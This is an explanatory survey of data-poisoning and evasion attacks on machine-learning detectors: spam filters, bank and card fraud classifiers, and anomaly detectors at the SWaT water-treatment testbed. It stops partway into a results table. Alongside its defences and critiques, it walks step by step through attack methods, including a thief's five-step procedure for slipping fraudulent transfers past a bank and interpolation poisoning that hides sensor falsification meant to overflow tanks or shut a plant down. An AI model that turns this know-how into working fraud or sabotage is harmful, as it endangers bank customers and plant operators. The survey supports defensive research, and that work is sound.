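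Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tested Kindred's idea within months, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. Using the Ling Spam collection and a simple Bayesian filter, they added 100 words to the body of every spam message and two to its subject line, all drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. The table shows precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam, and the share of legitimate mail lost, which follows from precision.

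| Filter | Precision before | Precision after | Legitimate mail lost before | Legitimate mail lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all words | 84.7% | 67.1% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| Uses only the most informative words | 94.5% | 84.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

A SpamAssassin (2004) presentation cited the report's attack as one that "does work", provided users train on the messages. Stern and colleagues saw no immediate danger. They had altered every spam message in the collection, which in practice would require all the largest spammers to cooperate. Each would have a reason to cheat. The added words raised the share of spam caught from 99.6% to 100%, and a spammer who left them out would get more of his own mail delivered. A filter with a long history of clean mail would also change slowly.

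One suggested defence is to ignore the most common words, or to move a word's score towards a neutral 0.5 if a stranger could easily guess the word. The filter would then rely on names and interests familiar to the user. This would weaken a dictionary attack, but would probably do less against a focused attacker who knows which names to use.

Graham-Cumming also tested his own poisoning attack, meant to get spam delivered. He sent large numbers of spam messages, each containing one invented word, to a filter that trained itself on everything it received. These messages lowered the score of every real spam word by reducing the share of all spam that contained it. After 341,700 of them, the filter's detection rate had fallen from 99.8% to just under 97%, and 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through. The attack took more than 3,000 junk messages for each real spam message delivered. He concluded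 that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

His verdict was reasonable for the attacks he reviewed. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues needed only 101 messages for their attack, so the number of messages was no longer an obstacle, though it was still unclear whether anybody had a motive to send them. Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, told the SpamBayes list about the new paper. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) remarked that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his own report. He thought RONI might be worth adding and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message.

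A token limit would exploit the dictionary attack's main weakness, its enormous messages. If the filter learned at most 1,000 tokens from each message, an attacker with a list of 90,000 words would need about 9,000 messages to do what 101 did before, nearly as many as the victim's whole mailbox contains. The limit would hardly affect the focused attack, which needs only the words of a single message.

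Mason's observation is useful evidence that dictionary attacks were not common, but a poisoned filter can look like a badly trained one. In May 2004 a SpamBayes user complained that more than half of his spam now scored no higher than "suspect", and blamed the innocent-sounding words that spammers had begun to add. Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, did not have this problem and suspected mistakes in the user's training data. Neither could tell from one mailbox which explanation was right. A focused attack would be even harder to spot, since its only symptom is a message that the victim never reads. Trend Micro's *spam messages contain random salad words* (2010) reports that spammers kept adding random words, but describes this as a way to get past Bayesian filters, so it's evidence of evasion and not of dictionary attacks.

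### False reports to Gmail

Large mail providers have firmer evidence of attempted poisoning, because they can see all their users' reports together. Gmail's users label mail by marking messages as spam or moving them out of the spam folder. Spammers can open accounts and do the same, so unlike the attackers in the SpamBayes study, they can choose the labels as well as the messages.

In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account shows that spammers try to poison a filter when they stand to gain from it, but not how often they succeed. They have a stronger reason to try this than the dictionary attack, because a false "not spam" report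 helps deliver their own mail and a shared filter protects a vast number of inboxes.

A shared filter is also harder to skew, because honest users' reports dilute the false ones. Bursztein advised limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply. If a spammer controls 10,000 accounts and each reports 100 messages a day, he contributes a million labels a day when the provider counts every report, but only 10,000 when it counts one report per account each day.

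Google still uses spam reports from users. In December 2024 it said that a new language model, trained on spam, phishing and malware, blocked 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. In September 2025 it said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. That figure is Google's own and doesn't cover legitimate mail sent to the spam folder, which is the harm a dictionary attack causes.

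Providers also rely more on who sent a message. In May 2025 Microsoft began requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer addresses, such as those at Outlook.com, to prove that the mail comes from the domain it names. An attacker can't fake that proof by adding ordinary words to a message, but he can pass the check by registering his own domain and sending from it.

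## How fraudulent payments enter a bank's training data

Banks, like mail providers, rely partly on customers' reports to label their training data. Customers can report only the frauds they notice, and a bank normally labels every other payment legitimate. A thief whose payment goes unnoticed therefore adds a mislabelled example to the training data for the bank's next model.

### How a bank scores a payment

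A transfer order contains only a few facts, such as the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and the network address of the device that sent it. A €900 payment to a new recipient may be routine for one customer and suspicious for another, so the bank compares the order with the customer's history. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, lists typical summaries of that history. The fraud detection system counts and totals the customer's payments over the last hour, day, week and month, both overall and for the same recipient or network address. It also checks whether the recipient is new and how far the amount is from the customer's average.

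Even the time of day needs some preparation, because 23:00 and 00:00 are only an hour apart but their hour numbers differ by 23. A program can instead place each time on a circle, with x = cos(2πt/86,400) and y = sin(2πt/86,400), where t is the number of seconds since midnight. The point for 23:00 is then equally far from the points for 22:00 and midnight.

The simplest profile is a one-dimensional version of the detector with a centre and a radius. Suppose a customer has made ten payments with an average of €200 and a standard deviation of €50. If the bank flags any payment more than three standard deviations above the average, this customer's limit is €350.

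A profile of this kind doesn't show whether a change affects everybody, as Christmas shopping does. Bolton and Hand, statisticians at Imperial College London, proposed peer group analysis, which compares each account with similar accounts. Weston, Hand and colleagues applied it to card accounts in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*. For each account, the program finds a group of accounts with similar past behaviour, and it flags the account if its behaviour later moves far from the group's. The method relies on similar accounts continuing to behave alike.

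Suppose a customer usually spends €300 a week, with a standard deviation of €100, and spends €800 in the week before Christmas. That is five standard deviations above her own average. If her peers spend €750 on average that week, with a standard deviation of €150, she is only a third of a standard deviation above them. Comparing customers with their peers can also cause false alarms, because an honest customer's spending will diverge from the group's if she moves house or loses her job.

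Both methods are anomaly detectors, but a classifier trained on confirmed fraud usually produces the final score, using the comparisons above as inputs. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) notes that fraud detection relies mainly on such supervised methods because unsupervised ones struggle to cover every kind of legitimate behaviour.

European Union rules require this kind of monitoring if a payment provider wants to skip the customer's second authentication step for some online payments. The provider must check for abnormal spending, an unusual device or location, and known fraud patterns. It must also keep its fraud rate within a limit, which for card payments is 0.13% for exemptions up to €100 and 0.01% for exemptions up to €500.

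UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, put losses to payment fraud at £1.17 billion for 2024. Of this, £722 million came from payments that the customer had not authorised, and the rest came from scams in which the customer made the payment. These scams are harder for a profile to catch because the order comes from the customer's own device. The worldwide totals that Lunghi and colleagues quote, $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020, come from a commercial website and are only a rough guide.

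### How a missed fraud becomes a training example

Since investigators generally check only flagged payments, the bank depends on customers to report fraud the detector misses. EU law gives customers up to 13 months to do so, and some never check their statements closely enough to notice. A bank that retrains every week or two will therefore train on recent frauds that are labelled legitimate because nobody has reported them yet.

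These errors do the most damage when the mislabeled payments resemble each other. Suppose 60 frauds are modest evening transfers to new accounts, and 100 honest payments look the same. Correct labels would mark 37.5% of these payments as fraud. But suppose the detector catches only five of the frauds and customers report another 15 before the bank retrains it. The other 40 enter the training data as legitimate, so only 20 of the 160 payments, or 12.5%, are labeled as fraud. A classifier that flags payments with at least a 25% chance of fraud would have flagged these if trained on correct labels, but will now let them through.

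A fraudulent payment that evades detection also poisons the next model's training data. The bank could wait several months for fraud reports before training on a payment, but it would then be slow to learn new kinds of fraud and legitimate changes in customers' spending.

A missed fraud also changes the customer's own profile, and it can do so before any retraining. Take the customer with the €350 limit again:

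1. The thief takes €340. The average rises to €213 and the standard deviation to €62, so the limit rises to €400.
2. He takes €395, and the limit rises to €462.
3. He takes €460, and the limit rises to about €538.

The thief has stolen €1,195 without triggering an alarm and can now take more than €500 at once. This is gradual poisoning. Each of his payments raised both the average and the spread, and the poisoning was quick because he made three of only 13 payments.

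Peer groups make this harder because the thief's payments don't change what the other customers spend. The protection weakens if the program keeps forming new groups from recent data, since it may then match the victim with customers who normally spend as much as the thief does.

### Evading and poisoning an Italian bank's detectors

Researchers at Politecnico di Milano have tested such attacks on records of real bank transfers. In the evasion study, Carminati and colleagues assumed that the thief had infected the victim's device or stolen the login details, and could read a month of past payments. For customers who made more than five payments a month, that month contained 18 payments on average.

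A thief can't set the detector's inputs directly. He chooses the amount and time of each payment, and the bank computes totals and averages from them. Many combinations of inputs are therefore impossible. For example, today's total can't be larger than this month's. Standard attacks on image classifiers adjust each input separately, so they may produce combinations that no series of payments could create.

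Carminati and colleagues describe a thief who trains his own copy of a fraud detector on other bank data and uses it to test his payments before he sends them. Between 60% and 100% of his payments got past the bank's detector, depending on which detector the bank used. Knowing more about the bank's detector made little difference unless he knew everything about it.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) added retraining to the experiment. It used two sets of transfers from one Italian bank, one from December 2012 to September 2013 and the other from October 2014 to February 2015. The thief trained his copy on the first set, which had 588,211 transfers, and attacked detectors trained on the second, which had 475,767. Experts had checked the legitimate transfers by hand. Frauds made up about 1% of the second set, and the researchers had generated close to nine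 in ten of them because they had few real examples.

Five of the six target systems were classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and XGBoost (a form of boosted decision trees). The sixth combined the random forest with an autoencoder, which is an anomaly detector. The results cover bank transfers and mostly classifiers, not card payments or distance-based detectors.

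The attack has five steps:

1. The thief studies the victim's past payments.
2. He drafts payments that imitate the victim's usual amounts and hours, and avoids sending many close together.
3. He tests each draft on his copy of the detector. If the copy rejects it, he lowers the amount and tries again, until the sum is no longer worth stealing.
4. He sends the drafts that pass. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and he loses that victim.
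5. He waits for the bank to retrain, then starts again with larger amounts.

The thief raised the amounts by up to 175% a round under the greediest of three strategies and by up to 75% under the most cautious. The researchers also tested three levels of knowledge. In the black-box case, the thief knows nothing about the detector. In the gray-box case, he knows its input features and retraining schedule but not its algorithm or training data. In the white-box case, he knows everything about it, which the researchers consider hardly achievable at a real bank.

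### How much the thief stole

Each simulation lasted two months and had 30 victims. The table shows averages over three simulations of the greedy strategy against detectors retrained every two weeks. The researchers designed the defence themselves.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | €239,000 | €36,000 | €871,000 | €361,000 |
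| Support vector machine | €350,000 | €31,000 | €1,029,000 | €162,000 |
| Neural network | €273,000 | €151,000 | €488,000 | €375,000 |
| Random forest | €65,000 | €4,000 | €347,000 | €127,000 |
| XGBoost | €265,000 | €0 | €468,000 | €146,000 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | €63,000 | €55,000 | €280,000 | €210,000 |

Without the defence, a thief with limited knowledge stole between €42,000 and €388,000, counting all the strategies. The detectors eventually flagged a payment for 53% to 91% of the victims, often after several others had gone through. Gray-box knowledge gave no consistent advantage over black-box knowledge. With white-box knowledge, the thief could test every payment on an exact copy of the detector, so the undefended detectors never flagged him.

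The random forest lost less than the other classifiers but raised more false alarms. Before the attack, it flagged 7.3% of legitimate transfers, or about 12,000 over the two months of test data. The support vector machine flagged 4.4%, or about 7,400. The simulation assumes that staff act on every alarm. A bank that could investigate only a fraction of them would have to raise the threshold, which would make the thief's task easier.

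Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference in most cases. The exception was the neural network facing a white-box thief, who stole between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining and between €461,000 and €555,000 with fortnightly. This may be because more frequent retraining gives the thief more chances to benefit from earlier frauds, but a result from one detector out of six is weak evidence for this.

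The experiment also does not show how much of the money the thief stole because he had poisoned the classifier. The reported poisoning rates imply that he got about 55 to 114 payments accepted in the black-box and gray-box cases, or at most 0.024% of the data set, whereas the training data held thousands of correctly labelled frauds. Paladini and colleagues point out that the stolen sums grew from week to week, but this could also be because the thief was deliberately raising his amounts and his accepted payments were changing the victims' profiles. A second simulation without retraining the classifier would have separated these effects, but they do not report one.

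The simulation also puts the bank at a disadvantage by assuming that no victim ever reports a theft. If the thief steals €350,000 in total, the average loss is about €11,700 per victim over two months. Many customers would notice a loss that large, although some malware has hidden payments from the victim's account page. One report could lead the bank to correct the labels on all the frauds against that customer and find other fraudulent payments to the same recipient. The researchers also concede that the thief's training data came from the bank he was attacking, which may have made his copy more accurate than it would be in practice.

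### Training on invented frauds

The researchers' defence shows the detector examples of the attack before it happens. At each retraining, the program does the following:

1. It trains a preliminary model in the usual way.
2. It takes random legitimate payments, keeps the amount and time, and changes details such as the recipient's account, the country and the network address.
3. It runs these invented frauds through the preliminary model and keeps those that the model accepts.
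4. It puts them into the training data in place of the original payments, labelled as frauds, and trains the final model.

A thief can imitate the amounts and times of the victim's payments, but he must send the money to his own account and usually places the order from his own device. The detector therefore learns to give more weight to features he can't easily imitate.

In the black-box and gray-box tests, the defence cut fraud losses by 98–100% with XGBoost and by 72–100% with the random forest. It worked mainly by catching the thief's first attempts. Once a payment got through, later ones were still hard to catch, and in some tests the amount stolen then grew faster each week than it did without the defence.

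The hybrid with the autoencoder gained much less. In the black-box tests, its losses changed by −34% to +32%, depending on the strategy. Chance may explain much of this, because each simulation had only 30 victims. Average losses also moved by as much as 46% under other defences that had no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to the choice of victims.

The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. If a detector flagged 5% of legitimate payments before, an 83% increase would raise that to about 9%. A white-box thief who also knew about the defence still stole at least €65,000 in every test, though this was 18% to 84% less than without the defence.

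The results may overstate how well the defence works, because the invented frauds it uses closely resemble the simulated attack. In both, the thief uses stolen login details on his own device. If malware instead redirects a payment that the victim is making, the network address and session are the victim's own, and only the recipient changes. The ordinary training data included frauds that redirected payments this way, but Paladini and colleagues didn't test a poisoning attack that did so.

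Sanitisation, which uses an anomaly detector to remove suspect payments before training, brought no consistent benefit in tests with either an autoencoder or a nearest-neighbour method. This is to be expected, because the detector removes payments that look unusual, and the thief designs his to resemble the victim's normal ones.

### Card payments and the Brussels data set

A card thief usually has less information than the thief in the Milan studies. He may have bought or copied the card number without seeing the owner's account. Card processors also keep a history of the shop's terminal, such as the number of recent frauds there, which neither the thief nor the cardholder can see.

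Much of the published research on card fraud uses one public data set from the Université Libre de Bruxelles. It contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. Accuracy is a useless measure for this data, because a program that labelled every payment legitimate would be 99.83% accurate. To protect customers, the publishers kept the time and amount of each payment but replaced the other measurements with 28 principal components, which are weighted combinations of the originals.

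The data contain no card numbers, so a researcher can't rebuild a customer's history or form a peer group. They also cover only two days, which is too short to study retraining or late reports. They are suitable for comparing classifiers on a fixed set of payments, and two studies from 2025 used them to test evasion.

### FRAUD-RLA

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for a thief who has no payment data of his own. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. For each stolen card, the program chooses the values the thief controls, such as the amount, and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, and uses these rewards to adjust its later choices.

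The researchers divided the inputs into those the thief controls, those he knows but can't change, and those he can't see. They tested the attack on the Brussels data and on artificial data, including payments from a simulator that keeps customer and terminal histories. Each detector combined a classifier with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows two of the harder settings for the thief. In the simulated data, he can't see or control either history. In the Brussels data, he can't see half the inputs, and he knows another quarter but can't change them.

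| Data | Classifier | Ordinary frauds missed by the classifier | Attack success over the first 300 attempts | Attack success over 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Simulated | Neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% |
| Brussels | Random forest | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Brussels | Neural network | 10% | 88% | 96% |

The random forest and the neural network miss about the same share of ordinary frauds, but the neural network is far easier to attack. In the simulated data, the attack does barely better than ordinary fraud against the random forest. A bank that compared the two classifiers only on past frauds would not discover this difference.

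The thief's limited knowledge is a realistic assumption. According to Lunghi and colleagues, earlier research found that most fraudsters don't seem to consider the cardholder's past behaviour in their first fraud with a stolen card. The number of attempts is less realistic, because the detector in the researchers' model blocks a card when it rejects a payment. In 4,000 attempts against the random forest in the simulated data, the thief would lose about 2,900 cards. Against the neural network, he would lose only about 60 cards in the first 300 attempts, a loss an organised group might accept.

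Lunghi and colleagues also assume that the thief learns at once whether each payment has succeeded, and that the detector never changes. In practice, an investigator may block the card hours after a payment has gone through, so the thief can't conclude from an accepted payment that the method is safe. The bank may also retrain the detector while the thief is still experimenting. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out delayed feedback, limits on how often a card can be used, and inputs that are categories instead of numbers. They conclude that the attack is not an immediate threat to any real system.

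Another simplification probably makes the thief's task harder than it would be at a real bank. The researchers balanced the data so that half of all payments were frauds, which made the classifiers more likely to flag a payment. The random forest on the simulated data flagged about 4% of legitimate payments. If frauds were as rare as in the Brussels data, only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A bank would probably choose a higher threshold, which would let more frauds through even without the attack.

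### Foe for Fraud

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, gave the attacker complete knowledge of one classifier and tested whether the same payments would fool another. The first classifier was logistic regression, which adds up the inputs with a weight for each and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. The attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, changes a payment x into

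x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the classifier's error on that payment and ∇ₓJ shows how the error changes with each input. Every input thus moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

With ε at 2.2, the share of frauds that logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Its accuracy stayed at 99% because frauds are so rare. The researchers then gave the 36 altered frauds that had fooled it to a random forest trained on the same data. The random forest missed 34 of them, which the paper reports as a 94% transfer rate. That rate covers only frauds that had already fooled logistic regression. Of all the frauds that logistic regression originally caught, a little under 40% got past both classifiers once altered.

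An attacker may also be able to disguise the 56% of frauds that the classifier still caught. Fok and colleagues found that a larger ε didn't reduce this figure further, and suggest that the attack's effectiveness has a limit. But in logistic regression, each step lowers the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a large enough step should get any fraud through. Rounding may explain why it didn't. If the predicted probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the computed gradient is zero and the attack leaves the payment unchanged.

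The main weakness of the experiment is that no thief can make these changes. The attack moves each of the 28 principal components up or down by 2.2, but a thief can choose only things like the amount, the shop and the time. The bank computes everything else, and there may be no real payment that produces the altered values. The changes are also large for some inputs. For example, the last component has a standard deviation of only about 0.33 in the Brussels data, so it moves by more than six standard deviations. An anomaly detector running beside the classifier might well flag such a payment.

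*Foe for Fraud* is therefore evidence that two classifiers trained on the same data can share weaknesses, so adding a second one may protect a bank less than it expects. The paper is a poor guide to how many fraudulent payments a real thief could get through.

### Poisoning at the scale of a card network

Neither 2025 study retrains the detector, so they don't show whether accepted card frauds would make the next model worse. Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning a card-fraud model is very difficult, because even many fraudsters working together could hardly add enough payments to affect a model trained on so many. If a processor handled 10 million payments a day, fraudsters would need about 144,000 accepted frauds in two months to match the highest black-box or gray-box share in the Milan experiment.

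They also suggested that it might take fewer, because detectors that adapt to changing habits often give more weight to recent payments. In the Milan detectors, a payment's weight fell with age t as e^(−t/k), with k equal to half a year, so a payment two weeks old had a weight of 0.93 and one six months old had a weight of 0.37. A thief's latest payments therefore counted about two and a half times as much as honest ones from six months before.

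The size of the network doesn't protect an individual customer's profile in the same way. The thief who raised one customer's limit from €350 to €538 needed only three payments, and would need three whether the bank had ten thousand customers or a hundred million.

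## Detecting faults and attacks in a water-treatment plant

Physical laws link the measurements in an industrial plant, so a false reading from one sensor may conflict with the readings from others, whereas a thief can choose the amount of a payment without disturbing the bank's other records. The plant's controllers also act on these readings, so an attacker who falsifies them to poison a detector changes what the plant does, and may be detected or cause damage earlier than he intended. Much of the research on such attacks uses recordings from one small water-treatment plant in Singapore.

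### The testbed and its staged attacks

The plant is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), opened in March 2015 by the research centre iTrust at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes it as a scaled-down copy of a modern treatment works. It produces about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, two kinds of filtration and ultraviolet treatment. Kaspersky, a security company that has worked with the plant's data, counts 25 sensors and 26 actuators (the pumps and valves that carry out commands). A small industrial computer controls each stage.

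Goh, Adepu and colleagues recorded the plant for 11 days for *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. They let it run normally for seven days and attacked it during the other four. Studies that use the data usually count 36 attacks, while iTrust lists 41. Each attack was meant to have a physical effect. In one, the attacker falsely reports a low water level in a tank that is nearly full, so the controller keeps the water flowing and the tank overflows.

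A detector trained on normal operation can detect this because the false level doesn't fit the other readings. If a tank with a floor area of one square metre receives 19 litres a minute and nothing leaves it, its level should rise by 19 millimetres a minute. In one of the SWaT attacks, the reported level rises by a millimetre a second, or 60 millimetres a minute, which this inflow couldn't cause. A broken level sensor or flow meter could produce the same mismatch. Like NASA's fault detector, such a system can detect both faults and attacks, but an engineer has to find out which has occurred.

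### Reconstruction error in a sequence of readings

Many detectors for industrial plants are autoencoders. Their input is usually a short sequence of readings, because a tank level of 60% may be normal while the tank is filling, but not if the level was 20% a minute earlier. One detector for SWaT takes four signals at 20 successive moments, or 80 numbers. The network compresses these to 53 numbers, then reconstructs the original 80. It can do this accurately only by learning how the signals normally move together, so it should reconstruct an abnormal sequence poorly.

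The detector compares each signal's reading x with its reconstruction x̂ and keeps the largest difference at each moment:

rₜ = maxⱼ |x̂ₜⱼ − xₜⱼ|,

where j runs over the signals. It raises an alarm only if r exceeds the threshold at every one of the last K moments, so that a brief spike doesn't cause a false alarm. With K = 3 and a threshold of 0.2, errors of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.22 raise an alarm, but errors of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.22 don't. The readings are scaled so that each signal's normal range is 1 unit wide, and a threshold of 0.2 therefore allows an error of a fifth of that range.

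### Two ways to build the poison

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) asked whether gradual poisoning works on autoencoders that operators retrain during use because pumps wear and processes change.

In the study, the attacker has replaced or reprogrammed a sensor in the plant, or sends false data along its cable. He can't enter the protected network between the controllers and the control room, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The detector learns only from readings that raised no alarm, so he can add training data by sending false readings that don't trigger one, but he can't change the data already stored. The study also assumes that he knows everything about the detector. The researchers later defended this assumption by noting that state-sponsored groups often carry out attacks on industrial plants.

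He has to meet three conditions. The detector must accept the poison, it must later accept the planned attack, and it must not start raising alarms on normal data. The simpler of the two methods, interpolation, moves from a normal sequence towards the attack:

1. The attacker builds a sequence halfway between the current one and the planned attack.
2. If the detector would flag it, he takes a smaller step.
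3. If the detector accepts it, he lets the detector retrain on it and tests whether the attack now passes.
4. If the attack still fails, he repeats the process from the new sequence.

For example, if a level sensor reads 0.2 and the attacker wants the detector to accept 0.8, he first tries 0.5. If this would raise an alarm, he may halve the step and try 0.35. Once the detector has learned from that reading, he can try 0.575, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.8.

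The second method, back-gradient optimisation, calculates which small change to the poison would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack. The poison x affects that error L only through the network's weights w, so the calculation needs

(∂w/∂x)ᵀ ∇L,

where ∂w/∂x shows how the trained weights depend on the poison and ∇L shows how the error depends on the weights. Training changes the weights many times without storing the intermediate values. The algorithm recovers them by running the training backwards, and adds up the poison's effect at each step. In a 2020 test with artificial signals, one round took 67 seconds, compared with about one second for interpolation.

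Both methods have to deal with overlapping sequences. A false reading appears in several sequences and must be consistent with the readings before and after it. The poison therefore has to imitate at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying.

### Why the 2020 and 2021 results differ

Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten of the SWaT attacks and failed with all ten. Most of the attacks pushed a sensor far beyond its normal range. In one, a water level reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings lay between 0 and 1. The researchers could get four attacks past the detector by scaling them down to between about a third and 70% of their original size. One of these needed no poison, because its error was already below the detector's threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped that one, and adding two related signals to the detector stopped the other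 three. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used the same two methods and reported that they usually worked. The 2021 paper doesn't cite the earlier one or explain the reversal, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
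|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded | Seven, recreated on data from normal operation |
| Falsified sensors | Water level, flow and pressure | Water level only |
| Size of the attacks | Often far beyond the normal range | At most the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the detector | Two, or four in some later tests | Three or four |
| Moments per sequence | 2 | 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Result | No original attack hidden | Interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 tests, back-gradient in 20 of 28 |

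The researchers recreated the attacks because the original recordings contain only the false readings, and a real attacker would also know the true ones. This made the experiment more realistic in one respect but also made the attacks smaller.

The size of an attack matters because the 2021 network can't output a value above 1, while normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5. On that scale, the level of 1.814 in the 2020 test becomes 1.314. Even a network that had learned to reconstruct it as 1 would be wrong by 0.314, well above the threshold of 0.2. Poisoning the training data therefore couldn't hide that attack, and the earlier result still stands for extreme readings. The later paper shows that an attacker can often hide a false reading that is plausible in itself but wrong at that moment, such as a report that a full tank is nearly empty.

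The 2021 results undermine one defence from 2020, which was to add related sensors to the detector. In two of the attacks, the detector used the same four signals in both studies. In 2020 these stopped even the reduced attacks, but in 2021 both attacks succeeded after one or two poisoned sequences when the detector looked at two moments at a time. Adding related sensors may help, but an operator can't rely on it alone.

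An attacker often has to keep poisoning the training data for a long time. In tests with artificial signals, some attacks needed more than 100 poisoned sequences, over ten times the length of the original training set. During such a long attack on a real plant, the plant's behavior may drift and undo the attacker's work, or an operator may notice the odd readings. The SWaT attacks usually needed fewer sequences. Successful interpolation took between one and 39, and generally more when the detector examined longer sequences.

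### When the plant reacts to the poison

An attacker altering a recording can change one sensor's values and leave the others as they were, but in a working plant the controller responds to the false value, which changes the true readings elsewhere. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore extended the work to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 41 measurements and 20 controllers that keep it stable.

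In one attack, a sensor gives falsely high readings of the flow of liquid out of a vessel for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to reduce the flow, and liquid builds up. When the false readings stop, the true flow looks far too low, so the controller opens the valve. The liquid rushes into the next vessel, its level passes the safety limit, and the plant shuts down.

The attacker has to keep the false readings within a narrow range, because the controllers can cancel out small disturbances and large ones trip the safety system immediately. Each poisoned sample is a milder version of the attack, and several of them can shut the plant down before the attacker is ready. The plant's reaction also changes other sensor readings, which the detector may flag, so the attacker has to predict those readings to know whether the poison will go undetected. In the web experiments, by contrast,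 the attacker could put the poison in parts of a request that the server ignored.

To handle this, the researchers trained one program to predict the other sensors' readings and another to predict shutdowns. They injected poison only when the estimated chance of a shutdown was low, typically below 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%. They used only interpolation, because the back-gradient method gave erratic results. All four attacks succeeded:

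| Attack | Alarms without poison | Alarms after poisoning | Poisoned sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to help the operators.

Poisoning can still work when controllers react, but these results assume a very well-prepared attacker. The shutdown predictors learned from 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack. An attacker couldn't run that many trials on a real plant unnoticed, so he would need an accurate simulator of it.

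Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial signals to test how much an attacker needs to know about the detector. Poison designed for one training method often worked on a detector trained by another. The 2022 paper gives success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative methods, but its results table has only half as many test cases as the text states. In the table, 13 of the 16 successful attacks (81%) also worked against one method and nine (56%) against the other. However, poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the sequence. It reduced that network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. Keeping the detector's design secret may therefore give some protection.

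### Three ways to slow the attacker

Both later papers tested three defences. The simplest is a lower threshold, which forces the attacker to falsify readings in smaller steps. For one SWaT attack, poisoning stopped working once the threshold fell below a certain limit. A threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms in the SWaT data. The main SWaT tests used 0.2 or 0.1, so the attacks succeeded partly because the threshold was higher than necessary. But a few days of recordings can't show how many false alarms a threshold of 0.05 would cause over a year of changing seasons and repairs.

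Longer sequences also help, because the attacker has to make the false readings consistent over more moments. They cost little in ordinary detection. Kravchik and colleagues measured this with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The score on SWaT was 0.846 when the detector looked at one moment at a time, and between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40 moments. But interpolation still hid six of the seven attacks from a detector that used 30 moments, so this defence mostly delays the attacker.

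The third defence runs two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The attacker then has to poison both with the same readings. For a moderate attack on artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against one detector and five against the other, but 62 against the pair. For a slightly smaller attack, the attacker needed only 12 against the pair. The researchers didn't test the pair on SWaT or on the simulated chemical plant.

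### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Attack data can also enter a plant's archive by mistake, when somebody forgets to label an attack, records the wrong start time, or merges two files carelessly. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect 11 detectors that are trained once on an archive rather than continuously.

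They used 449,919 readings from SWaT, of which 12.14% came from attacks. They trained each detector on normal readings and contaminated the training data in three ways:

- **Random insertion** adds randomly chosen attack readings as if they were normal.
- **Similarity-targeted insertion** adds the attack readings closest to the centroid of the normal data.
- **Added noise** slightly changes some of the normal readings.

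Each method affected a number of readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The table shows each detector's results with clean training data and its lowest F1 score across the 12 combinations of method and percentage. The lowest score, in the last column, is the clean F1 score minus the largest reported drop.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Lowest F1 |
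|---|---|---|---|---|
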